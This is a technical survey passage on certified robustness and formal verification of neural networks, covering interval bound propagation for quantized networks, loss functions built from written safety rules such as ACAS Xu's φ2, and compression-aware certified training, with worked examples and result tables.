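Splitting the input range can tighten interval bounds enough to complete a proof. For example, let the input x be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and let two neurons compute x and 3 − x. Class A's score is the sum of the two neurons, which is always 3, and class B's score is always 1. Over the whole range, each neuron lies in [0, 3], so IBP bounds A's score by [0, 6] and cannot prove that A always scores higher than B. Splitting the range once puts x in either [0, 1] or [2, 3]. In the first half, the neurons lie in [0, 1] and [2, 3], so A scores at least 2. The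 second half gives the same bound, which completes the proof after IBP has checked three boxes, the full range and its two halves.

If B's score were 2 instead of 1, both halves would still fail, because A's lower bound would only equal B's score. The procedure would cut again, into four boxes of one input each. Every interval would then have radius 0, so IBP would run the network on each input and find A's exact score of 3.

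The procedure is complete because an integer network has only finitely many inputs within any given radius, so repeated cutting must eventually reach single inputs. Lechner and colleagues prove termination by squaring the number of inputs in each box on the list and adding up the squares. Cutting a box of four inputs in half reduces its contribution from 16 to 4 + 4 = 8, and discarding a box also reduces the total. Since the total is a non-negative whole number that falls at every step, the procedure must stop.

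Ties cause a small gap in the proof. Suppose a box contains only one input, and on that input the correct class ties with another class but wins because it has the lower class number. The strict test in step 2 fails, step 3 finds no counterexample because none exists, and step 4 cannot divide a single input. Running the network on that input and applying its tie rule would close the gap.

Lechner and colleagues contrast their result with IBP for real-valued networks, which is known to be incomplete. The incompleteness result comes from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which concerns interval bounds without splitting. Splitting also helps for real-valued networks because the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, and verification eventually succeeds whenever the right class leads by some fixed margin over the whole region.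 Quantized networks have finitely many inputs, so splitting terminates even without such a margin.

The guarantee is of little practical use for images. With a radius of 4 levels, each pixel can take up to nine values, so a 784-pixel image has up to 9^784 versions, or about 10^748. Halving the box once in every coordinate would produce 2^784 boxes. The procedure's advantage over solvers is speed, since both the bounds and the PGD search run on a GPU.

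### A robust network always exists in one dimension

Lechner and colleagues also prove an existence theorem for inputs that consist of a single integer. If any two training points are at least 2ε apart, some quantized ReLU network correctly classifies every integer strictly within ε of each training point. The number of neurons it needs grows at most in proportion to the number of training points times the number of such integers around each.

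The proof builds a network that memorizes the answers. It lists all the integers that need a given label and provides a small detector for each. For an integer a, such a detector is

ReLU(z − a + 1) − 2·ReLU(z − a) + ReLU(z − a − 1)

The detector for an integer a equals 1 at z = a and 0 at every other integer. At z = a + 2, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Multiplying each detector by its integer's label and adding the results gives the right label at every listed integer. The paper's own construction uses five neurons per integer. The formula printed in its appendix appears to contain a sign error, since it equals zero for every z, but the proof works with the detector above.

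For three training points and ε = 4, seven integers are less than 4 away from each point, so the network needs 21 detectors, or 105 hidden neurons in the paper's construction. An image would need one detector for each of its permitted versions, and there are up to 3^784 of these even if each pixel can change by only one level. The theorem therefore has very little bearing on the networks in the experiments, and it doesn't show that training would find a robust network where one exists.

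According to Lechner and colleagues, the same statement is false for real-valued networks. They cite a dataset from Mirman and colleagues with three points, −2, 0 and 2, where the middle one has a positive label and the others negative labels. They write that no network with continuous activation functions can classify it robustly at radius 1. But this simple ReLU network does so:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

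It is positive strictly between −1 and 1 and negative beyond, as robustness strictly within radius 1 requires. If the requirement included the points −1 and 1, each would need two contradictory labels, and no classifier could satisfy it.

Mirman and colleagues prove a narrower result. Robust ReLU networks for such data always exist, but no ReLU network lets interval bounds prove robustness for every box inside the three regions. For the network above and inputs between −0.6 and 0.6, both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 0.6], so IBP gives a lower bound of −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.4. They also show that no network with a single hidden layer lets interval bounds prove robustness at radius 0.5 for all of nine points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels.

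The two settings differ in their inputs. A real-valued ReLU network with the same detectors would also classify the listed integers correctly, since it never has to handle the numbers between them. Intervals alone would mostly fail to prove this in either arithmetic, but for integer inputs, splitting can finish the proof.

### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Lechner and colleagues trained one network per dataset with eight-bit weights and activations. The MNIST network has five convolutional layers and the Fashion-MNIST network has three, and both have two fully connected layers. They ran the splitting procedure on the whole test set with a limit of 20 seconds per image. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of the two earlier SMT encodings. Radii are in brightness levels.

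| Method | MNIST clean | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion clean | Fashion, radius 1 | Fashion, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding | 97.1 | 92 | 0 | 85.6 | 44 | 0 |
| Henzinger and colleagues' encoding | 97.1 | 99 | 53 | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
| QA-IBP | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

At a radius of 4 levels, QA-IBP certifies 95.6% of MNIST images and 59.8% of Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 53% and 36% for the better of the two encodings. It also has the highest clean accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy comes at least partly from the architecture, because the two SMT rows are for a much smaller, fully connected six-bit network with 52,650 parameters. The QA-IBP network for MNIST has about 3 million weights in its convolutional layers alone.

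The rows also cover different images. Henzinger and colleagues checked about 100 test images at each radius, and only 50 for Fashion-MNIST at the larger radii, because each check took so long. This explains how the second row can show a higher certified accuracy at radius 1 (99%) than clean accuracy (97.1%). The SMT figures also seem to include every image the solver decided, whether robust or vulnerable. At radius 4 on Fashion-MNIST, it decided 18 of 50 images (36%). Some of those may have been vulnerable, so the table may overstate the older methods' certified accuracy.

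More importantly, the comparison changes both the training and the verifier. Henzinger and colleagues trained their network with simulated rounding but not for robustness, so many of the images may have had counterexamples at radius 4. The table shows that a network trained for interval proofs and checked with intervals does better than an ordinary network checked with an SMT solver, but not how an SMT solver would perform on a small network trained with QA-IBP.

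The speed comparison is more convincing, because QA-IBP was tested on much larger networks, which puts it at a disadvantage. Lechner and colleagues cite a mean time per image of over three hours for Giacobbe and colleagues' eight-bit network, and of 90 seconds (MNIST) and 49 seconds (Fashion-MNIST) for Henzinger and colleagues' six-bit network. QA-IBP never took more than 20 seconds per image.

Real-valued networks reach high certified accuracy on MNIST at much larger radii. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reached 97.8% at a radius of 0.1, about six times the radius of 4 brightness levels, and *CTBENCH* reports more than 93% at 0.3 for recent methods. QA-IBP's 95.6% is a large advance for multi-bit integer networks but is still far behind what certified training achieves in floating point.

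### Training contributes more than splitting

To separate the effect of splitting from that of training, Lechner and colleagues checked the same two networks again without splitting. They computed the bounds once for the whole region, ran PGD once, and recorded the image as undecided if neither settled the question. The table gives the percentage of undecided images, which the paper's caption mistakenly describes as decided.

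| Verifier | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion, radius 1 | Fashion, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds and PGD, no splitting | 0.35 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 19.23 |
| With splitting | 0.35 | 3.47 | 3.93 | 18.51 |

Splitting settles 4 more of the 10,000 MNIST images at radius 4 and 72 more of the Fashion-MNIST images. These small increases support Lechner and colleagues' conclusion that most of the gains come from the training. Each cut narrows the range of only one of the 784 pixels, so the few thousand cuts that might fit into 20 seconds hardly change the bounds. Splitting on a ReLU deep inside the network, as leading verifiers for real-valued networks do, can tighten many bounds at once.

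On Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, 59.8% of images are certified and 18.51% are undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.8% to 78.3%. A stronger verifier might therefore raise certified accuracy by up to 18.5 points without any change to the network. On MNIST at the same radius, the possible gain is at most 3.5 points.

### Failure on CIFAR-10

The method did not scale to colour photographs. Lechner and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST architecture on CIFAR-10 with three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

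| Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, radius 1 (%) | Certified, radius 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 22.4 |
| 0.00005 | 39.6 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| 0.00001 | 83.1 | 0 | 0 |

None of these networks is useful, because the first two misclassify most images even without an attack and the third has no provable robustness. Even binarized networks did better: Jia and Rinard certified 22.55% at twice the larger radius, with a clean accuracy of 35.00%. Larger QA-IBP networks had high accuracy but no robustness, like the network in the last row, and so did those trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

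Between the second and third rows of the table, clean accuracy rises by more than 43 points while certified accuracy falls to zero. This looks more like a breakdown of training than the familiar trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Lechner and colleagues first describe. Their own diagnosis also suggests a breakdown, since they found that many hidden neurons hit the ends of the quantization range in the interval computation but not in the ordinary one.

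The example neuron has this problem. For the centre input, the rounded value is 2, which lies within the range from 0 to 3. Its slope with respect to the first weight is 5/4, so ordinary training can adjust the weight. The upper bound is 4 before clamping and 3 after. A small change in the weight shifts the unclamped bound slightly but leaves the clamped bound at 3, so the clamped bound's slope is 0.

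Suppose the neuron's output adds to the score of a wrong class, so lowering its upper bound would reduce the loss. Reducing the first weight from 3 to 2 would lower the largest sum to 2·6 − 2·1 = 10 and the upper bound from 3 to 2. However, the gradient through the upper bound is zero, so it does not lead gradient descent to make this change. The straight-through estimator does not help, because it replaces only the slope of the rounding, and the slope of the clamp is still zero.

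The lower bound has a similar problem at 0, as in any ReLU network, but the upper limit is specific to quantized networks. A ReLU in a real-valued network has no upper limit, so even a very large upper bound still has a gradient, and training can reduce it. In the example, if both ends of the integer interval reach their limits, the interval becomes [0, 3], which contains the neuron's output for any weights and any input. Once this happens to a whole layer, the loss provides no gradient for the layers before it.

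In deep networks, the intervals quickly grow to cover the full range of activation values. The CIFAR-10 network stores activations in steps of 1/16 up to just under 16, assuming no sign bit. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a radius of 4 levels gives an interval about 0.03 wide. Müller and colleagues measured growth of at least tenfold per layer in most layers of real-valued networks. Even at tenfold, the width would be 0.3 after one layer, 3 after two and 31 after three, about twice the whole range. This estimate is rough because the growth factors come from other networks, but it is consistent with larger networks failing even on MNIST.

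The failure may also explain why weight decay made such a difference. Weight decay shrinks weights even when they receive no gradient, and smaller weights give narrower intervals. Strong weight decay could therefore keep the bounds below the ceiling, but make the weights too small for an accurate classifier. Lechner and colleagues do not test this explanation directly.

### Adapting the range to the bounds

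Lechner and colleagues suggest that the quantization range should follow the intervals instead of the ordinary activations. Several training methods already adjust the range. PACT, for instance, learns the largest representable value by gradient descent, and another widely used scheme tracks a moving average of the activations. Both base their adjustments on the values in an ordinary forward pass. The example neuron's value in that pass is 2, so neither method would extend the range beyond 3.

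A range that follows the bounds would have to reach 4, which requires a coarser step because the output is still limited to two bits. Changing M from 1/4 to 1/8 turns the sums 6, 11 and 16 into the outputs 0, 1 and 2, and the upper bound regains its slope. But the sums 8 and 12, which used to give the outputs 2 and 3, now both give 1. If the bounds in some layer were eight times as wide as the range of ordinary activations, the activations would use only an eighth of the available values, and an eight-bit layer would effectively have five bits.

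The range would also have to stay fixed after training. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) distinguishes static quantization, which fixes the range in advance, from dynamic quantization, which recalculates it for each set of activations while the network runs. Dynamic quantization is often more accurate, but it would break the soundness argument for QA-IBP. A rise in one activation could widen the range, make the step coarser and lower the integers of the other activations, so the layer would no longer be monotone.

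No published follow-up appears to adapt the range in this way. Xu and Singh cite QA-IBP, but their method guards against changes to the weights and leaves the clamping of activations unchanged. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, bound rounding and clamping together. They use zonotopes, sets that capture how values depend on shared sources of uncertainty, whereas intervals give only each value's lower and upper bounds. On ACAS Xu networks at the two smallest radii tested, their bounds on the quantization error were 70% to 85% narrower on average than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, but at larger radii QEBVerif's bounds were tighter. Debbas and colleagues verify networks that are already trained, and their method might not work for training, where tighter bounds have often produced worse results.

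Methods from floating-point training might also help by keeping the intervals narrow. Melis and colleagues describe an initialization by Shi and colleagues that makes the bounds grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and a regularizer that stabilizes early training. Lechner and colleagues mention SABR, whose smaller boxes would reach the ceiling less often.

Changing the gradient rule may be the simplest option to test. Jia and Rinard improved the certified accuracy of binarized networks by letting part of a blocked gradient through. A similar rule for the upper clamp would give the saturated bound in the example a nonzero gradient without making the output coarser or affecting the soundness of the final proof. Lechner and colleagues do not report trying it.

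## Training losses built from written safety rules

A safety rule for a controller, unlike local robustness, also has to hold in states far from any training example. The training loss can penalize violations of the rule either at individual inputs or on proved output bounds.

### A rule for ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for each class of encounter. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The aircraft receives the advice with the lowest score, according to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023).

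A rule known as φ2 covers intruders that are far away and much slower. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, give the conditions as a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" (COC) must not have the largest score, so the network must never rank staying on course as the worst option:

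y_COC < y_WL or y_COC < y_WR or y_COC < y_SL or y_COC < y_SR

Robustness requires all of its inequalities to hold, while φ2 requires only one of these four. Of the 45 original networks, 34 violate φ2, the most for any rule in the standard set.

### Penalties at single points

A differentiable logic translates "and", "or" and comparisons into arithmetic, so that a rule becomes a number that gradient descent can reduce. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced one of the first such logics designed for neural networks. Its main translations are

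a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0)
A and B becomes L(A) + L(B)
A or B becomes L(A) · L(B)

where L(A) is the loss for statement A. A strict inequality a < b adds a fixed penalty ξ when a equals b. The loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is, and a product is zero if any factor is.

For a network with three outputs and the rule "output 1 must not be the largest", the scores 5, 4 and 3 give a loss of (5 − 4)·(5 − 3) = 2. The slope of the loss is 3 with respect to output 1, −2 with respect to output 2 and −1 with respect to output 3. A gradient step therefore lowers output 1 and raises output 2, the closer competitor, twice as fast as output 3. The product gives a weak training signal when all the gaps are small. If each of the four competitors in φ2 is 0.1 below the largest score, the loss is 0.0001 and its slope with respect to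 each competitor is −0.001.

During training, DL2 uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find an input that breaks the rule, then updates the weights to reduce the loss at that input. Fischer and colleagues found that including the input limits in the loss makes the search harder, because the search tends to reduce one term of the loss but not the other.

The DL2 experiments covered image classification and predicting distances in graphs, but not ACAS Xu. The table shows four of the image results, in per cent. The Lipschitz rule limits how fast the outputs may change as the input changes. The segment rule requires the outputs for a blend of two images to be close to the same blend of the two images' outputs.

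| Rule | Dataset | Accuracy, without / with the rule | Rule satisfied, without / with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 / 92.18 | 0.00 / 99.95 |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 / 81.10 | 0.00 / 98.64 |
| Cars score higher as trucks than as dogs | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 / 88.99 | 50.47 / 99.42 |
| Segment | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58 / 87.77 | 21.24 / 53.16 |

Training with rules like these took roughly ten times as long per epoch. A rule can also improve accuracy when labels are scarce. Fischer and colleagues labelled only a fifth of the training images in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For the unlabelled images, they required the total probability of each group of related classes, such as people or trees, to be close to 0 or 1. Accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%.

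### What a verifier finds in these networks

The percentages in the table come from a gradient search, so they are not proofs. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) measured how search results differ from verified results in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. They trained networks with several logics, then ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on a random subset of test images with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The next table gives their average percentages over five training runs for robustness on MNIST at a radius of 0.2.

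| Logic used in training | Accuracy | Attack fails | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

In the Gödel row, attacks failed on 94.7% of the images, but Marabou found a counterexample for nearly every image it checked. The attack seems to have used the gradients of the same logic. These become zero once the rule holds at the current input, so they can't guide the attack toward a violation.

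QLL (quantitative linear logic) is Flinkow and colleagues' own proposal. It lets the loss go below zero when a rule holds with room to spare, so the gradient doesn't vanish. For "a or b" it uses a smooth version of the minimum:

−(1/p) · ln( e^(−pa) + e^(−pb) )

For the scores 5, 4 and 3, the gaps a and b are 1 and 2, and the formula with p = 5 gives 0.999, close to the true minimum of 1. But if both gaps are 0.1, the formula gives −0.04, even though output 1 is still the largest. A negative QLL loss doesn't prove that the rule holds, even at a single input. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound relating the loss value to whether the rule is satisfied.

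QLL's lead on MNIST is large but unstable, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five runs. On a harder rule, which forbids a classifier of dice photographs from reporting two opposite faces at once, the verified share was 14.7% with QLL, 3.2% with DL2, and 6.2% without any rule in training.

### Penalties on proved bounds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, apply the loss to bounds on the outputs over a whole region of inputs. Suppose that a sound method gives y₁ in [2, 5], y₂ in [4, 7] and y₃ in [1, 6], and that output 1 must not be the largest. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

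min over j of max(0, upper bound of y₁ − lower bound of y_j)

Output 2 gives 5 − 4 = 1 and output 3 gives 5 − 1 = 4, so the loss is the smaller value, 1. Training can remove it by lowering the upper bound of y₁ or raising the lower bound of y₂. Once the upper bound of y₁ is below the lower bound of y₂, y₂ is greater than y₁ for every input in the region, which proves that the rule holds there.

ART can prove a rule because its loss covers every input in the region, while a DL2 loss of zero covers only the inputs that the search visited. Their different translations of "or" don't affect whether they can yield a proof, since DL2's product would also work on bounds, where it would give 1·4 = 4. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the translation of rules into losses the weakest form of property-based training, and adds that stronger methods such as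 IBP usually handle fewer kinds of property. ART is less restricted, since it accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities on the outputs, as long as the input region is a box.

If the bounds are loose, ART splits the region. Splitting is especially useful for a rule with "or", because a proof on a single box requires one other output that exceeds output 1 everywhere in the box. Suppose y₁ lies in [2, 4] and y₂ in [5, 7] in one half of the region, while y₁ lies in [3, 5] and y₃ in [5.5, 6] in the other. The rule holds in the first half because y₂ > y₁ and in the second because y₃ > y₁, although neither comparison could be proved for the whole region.

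Lin and colleagues illustrate the full procedure with a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. Objects ahead that are stationary or approaching must get a higher score for "report" than for "ignore". The initial bounds on the scores are [−4.25, 6.25] for "report" and [0.125, 7.625] for "ignore", which gives a loss of 11.875/√2, or about 8.4. Halving both input ranges reduces the largest loss in any part to about 6.5 before any weight changes. After 11 rounds of splitting and training, the loss is zero on all 76 parts, which proves that the network satisfies the rule.

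### ART on ACAS Xu and collision detection

For ACAS Xu, ART split the regions into up to 5,000 boxes before the first weight update. In each later round, it split the 200 boxes with the largest loss, dividing each along the input whose range seemed to contribute most to that loss. It computed the bounds with DeepPoly, which tracks linear relations between neurons and gives tighter bounds than plain intervals.

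The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs at random and labelled them with the original networks' advice. Accuracy in the table means agreement with that advice, which may be unsafe when it comes from one of the 36 networks that violated at least one of their safety rules.

| Original networks | Splitting | Networks proved safe | Mean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) |
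|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 36 | 96.10 | 90.38 |
| 36 unsafe | No | 34 | 94.45 | 87.88 |
| 9 safe | Yes | 9 | 96.25 | 93.82 |
| 9 safe | No | 8 | 94.29 | 86.32 |

All 45 networks were formally verified after an average of 69 seconds of training each. Training on bounds without splitting was enough for 42 of them. Adding splitting made it possible to verify the other three and raised accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

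The accuracy figures may be slightly optimistic. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), which proposes a competing method, also obtained 45 safe networks with ART but measured mean accuracies of 94.4% and 94.3% for the two groups. Losing almost six points of accuracy is hard to justify on safety grounds for networks that were already safe.

Lin and colleagues also trained eight representative networks on 5,000 points sampled from the regions the rules cover. The loss was the same distance to the rule, but computed without bounds. This failed to enforce the rules in most cases, as did training on counterexamples from a verifier. Because the points were random, the test is weak evidence about DL2's more targeted search.

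In a second benchmark, the network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The benchmark has 500 rules, each covering a small region around a data point. Its own network satisfies 328 of them with 99.87% accuracy. The network trained with ART was proved to satisfy 481, with 96.83% accuracy. When ART was run without splitting, the number proved fell to 420 and accuracy to 86.3%. The loss never reached zero on this task, so even with splitting, 19 rules remained unproved.

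### Controllers in motion

Flinkow and colleagues (2025) applied DL2 and several other logics to a controller for a gliding drone modelled on a flying seed. The controller shifts the drone's centre of mass to follow a straight path, and its output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. One rule requires an output of at least 0.187 when the drone is far above the path, and another requires at most 0.187 when it is just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly.

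The second rule failed at every random test point after ordinary training. After training with DL2, it held at all of those points and at 95.31% of the points selected by gradient search, but the controller's typical error rose from 3% to 10% of the output range. Flinkow and colleagues did not verify the controller, and they write that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees".

Rules about a single output also don't cover its later effects. A controller can obey a limit at every step and still steer the system into a state from which no output can keep it safe. Some researchers therefore train the controller together with a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, whose value must decrease along every path until the system settles. This requirement applies to every state in a region, so a bound-based loss can cover it.

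*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this form of certified training, which replaces training regions with smaller ones where necessary. For a simulated quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) trains a controller with a certificate that neighbouring paths converge, which is useful for tracking a moving target. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) runs verification in every training iteration. *Trainify* groups states into coarse cells and refines them when verification fails.

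### Bounds from an integer network

DL2, ART and the two studies by Flinkow and colleagues all use full-precision networks. The work on certificates also treats the controller as a real-valued function. ART could provide a proof for an integer network only if its bounds included the rounding and clamping, as QA-IBP's bounds do.

As with QA-IBP's loss, a value of zero would still allow a tie, for instance at 5 if y₁ lies in [2, 5] and y₂ in [5, 7]. The rule in Lin and colleagues' car example has the same problem, since it is strict but its loss is zero at a tie. For integers the remedy is simple, because y₁ < y_j means the same as y₁ + 1 ≤ y_j:

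min over j of max(0, upper bound of y₁ + 1 − lower bound of y_j)

The original bounds, with y₂ in [4, 7], now give a loss of 2, and a loss of zero again proves that the rule holds. DL2's penalty ξ is positive at a tie but has zero gradient, so adding 1 works better there too. If a rule concerns the advice given, it also matters how the device breaks ties. For example, if the device picks the first of several equal lowest scores and "clear of conflict" comes first, a rule against advising "clear of conflict" requires another score to be strictly lower.

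The numbers in the rule must also become integers. If eight bits cover the drone's output range, the threshold of 0.187 falls at 127.5, so the integer output must be at least 128. For the inputs, suppose one unit of distance is 250 feet and the device rounds down. A distance of 55,950 feet satisfies φ2's condition and becomes 223, so a proof that starts at 224 would miss it and every other permitted distance below 56,000 feet.

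DeepPoly would need a linear enclosure for rounding, such as x − 1 ≤ ⌊x⌋ ≤ x, which adds as much as one unit of slack at every neuron. φ2 allows every angle, so its first box is wide and would probably push many integer bounds to the ends of their range, where QA-IBP's gradient disappears. Splitting the box before the first update, as ART does, might prevent this. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five inputs once gives only 32 boxes, so splitting takes far less computation than it would for images. None of these studies tests the combination.

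The closest work on integer networks quantizes them after training. *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers* (Bachiri, 2025) uses Marabou to find the largest disturbance under which an ACAS Xu network still satisfies its rules. A second tool then chooses a fixed-point format that keeps the quantization error below that threshold. For example, if output 2 always exceeds output 1 by at least 0.4, it will still be larger after rounding as long as each output shifts by less than 0.2. This approach only preserves rules that the network already satisfies, so it can't make the 34 original networks that violate φ2 satisfy it.

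Rule-based training has produced 45 full-precision networks proved to satisfy the ACAS Xu rules, but no integer ones. It has not produced a proved integer controller either, since Giacobbe and colleagues trained their pole-balancing controller without a safety rule. No one knows how much accuracy an integer version of ART would lose.

### When the written rule is wrong

A proof covers the rule as written, which may not be what the designer meant. Lin and colleagues introduce ACAS Xu with the rule that the network should advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is distant and slow. The network advises whichever of five actions has the lowest score, so this rule requires "clear of conflict" to score lowest. The formal rule for this situation, φ2, only requires that it not score highest. A network that gives it the second-highest score satisfies φ2 but still advises the aircraft to turn.

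Translating a rule into numbers can introduce further errors. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) correctly state that φ2 applies to intruder speeds of at most 60 feet per second, but the box they print has 60 as the lower limit. A proof over that box would cover only intruders faster than those in the rule. The paper has no ACAS Xu experiment, so the wrong box affected no result. A table in the same paper also prints DL2's "and" as a product and its "or" as a sum, the reverse of the original. With this version, a network could bring the loss for "A and B" to zero by satisfying only A.

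Using the same written rule for both training and verification prevents some of these errors. Vehicle, a specification language that *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) discusses, compiles a written rule into a loss. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) also used it to pass their rules to the verifier Marabou. If the rule itself is wrong, however, the network will learn the wrong rule and the verifier won't detect the mistake.

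Some rules don't fit the training method, which requires each rule to apply within a box that has fixed limits for each input. In the drone's original rules, the limits on its height depend on its horizontal position because the path slopes. A large box therefore imposes the rule on states it wasn't meant to cover, while a small box leaves out some of the intended states.

Domain experts may also disagree about which violations matter. *DeepSafe* (2017) searched one ACAS Xu network for small input changes that alter its advice. The network's developers first had to limit the search to plausible changes by fixing both speeds and one of the angles. Experts on the system then judged the violations it found to be border cases of little interest. Training the network to eliminate such violations could reduce its accuracy in encounters that matter more.

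## Compression-aware certified training

QA-IBP fixes one integer format before training, so a developer who wants the same classifier with 8-bit integers on one chip and 16-bit floating-point numbers on another has to train it twice. CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets) instead trains one set of weights that should stay provably robust under several kinds of compression. Xu and Singh published it as a preprint in June 2025, and no revised or peer-reviewed version seems to have followed.

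The same idea already existed for accuracy. *Robust Quantization* (Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues, 2020) points out that quantization-aware training makes a network depend on its bit-width and on exactly how it rounds. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) reports that such a network is often the most accurate at the bit-width it was trained for but loses accuracy at others, which is a problem when hardware platforms use different quantization schemes.

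### Training on a set of copies

At each training step, CACTUS forms a set C that contains the current network and one or more compressed copies of it. The loss for a training example x with label y is the average over the set:

(1/|C|) · Σ L(g(x), y), summed over all networks g in C

Here L combines the ordinary loss on the clean input with a certified loss. All the copies derive from the same stored weights, so every update affects all of them. Suppose L is 0.4 for the full network and 1.6 for a compressed copy. An update that changes these to 0.5 and 1.0 lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.75, so training can make the full network slightly worse while making the compressed one much better.

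Training lasts 100 passes over the data. The first 250 batches use only the ordinary loss, and the weight of the certified loss rises to 0.75 over the next 250. On CIFAR-10, with 32 images per batch, the weight reaches its maximum about a third of the way through the first pass, which is early given how large the bounds of an untrained network are.

Xu and Singh apply CACTUS to pruning, which sets some weights to zero, as well as to quantization. For pruning, the share of weights removed from the compressed copy varies at random between 25% and 75% from batch to batch. Adding more copies hardly helps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 70% of the weights removed, using five pruned copies instead of one increased certified accuracy from 32.46% to 32.51% and training time from 416 to 1,124 minutes.

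### A worst-case change in place of rounding

A rounded copy would bring back the zero gradients of rounding. CACTUS therefore replaces it with a copy whose weights are θ + Δ*, where Δ* is the change that maximises

L_std(f_{θ+Δ}(x), y) + L_cert(f_{θ+Δ}(x), y), subject to |Δ_i| ≤ η for every weight i

L_std is the ordinary loss and L_cert is the certified loss. The technique, adversarial weight perturbation, comes from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which does not address quantization. Adversarially trained networks are often much more robust on their training images than on new ones, and training on perturbed weights narrows this gap. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the technique raised test accuracy under attack at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%.

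*Gradient ℓ₁ Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh et al., 2020) had also treated rounding as a bounded change. If g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, a small change Δ in the weights changes the loss by about Σ Δ_i g_i. If each Δ_i is at most η in size, the largest increase is about η · Σ |g_i|, which occurs when every Δ_i has size η and the same sign as g_i. For two weights with slopes 0.8 and −0.3 and η = 0.05, that is 0.055. Alizadeh and colleagues penalize Σ |g_i| during training and can then quantize one set of weights to different bit-widths.

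Theorem 4.1 in the CACTUS preprint connects the worst-case change to rounding. If the quantization step q is at most η, then

L_std(f_{θ+Δ*}(x), y) + L_cert(f_{θ+Δ*}(x), y) ≥ L_std(f_Q(x), y) + L_cert(f_Q(x), y)

where f_Q is the network with rounded weights. The proof is short. Rounding to the nearest multiple of q moves a weight by at most q/2, so the rounded weights are among the candidates from which Δ* was chosen, and the maximum is at least as large as the loss of any candidate. This argument needs only q ≤ 2η, and the appendix states the theorem with that weaker condition. It also assumes that no weight lies outside the representable range, since clipping can move a weight further than q/2.

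The theorem requires the exact worst case, whereas training finds an approximate one by following gradients, as Xu and Singh acknowledge. An example with a single weight w shows how the inequality can then fail. Let the loss be

w − 0.5 + 10 · ReLU(0.61 − w)

with w = 0.62, q = 0.1 and η = 0.05. The loss is 0.12 and its slope is 1, so a gradient step raises w to 0.67, where the loss is 0.17. Rounding lowers w to 0.60, where the loss is 0.20, more than the loss used in training. The exact worst case is at 0.57, with a loss of 0.47, and would have covered the rounded weight.

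Wu, Xia and Wang take one gradient step in the weights by default and found that five or ten steps gave almost the same robustness. This justifies using one step for their purpose, but it doesn't show that one step comes close to the worst case.

The library auto_LiRPA can treat a network's weights as uncertain inputs and compute sound bounds on the outputs for all permitted values of those weights. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses it to train on an upper bound of the loss over all weights within a given Euclidean distance of the current ones. When that bound is close to zero, so is the loss for every set of weights within that distance. The code is in auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, which describes the training as "reasonably fast".

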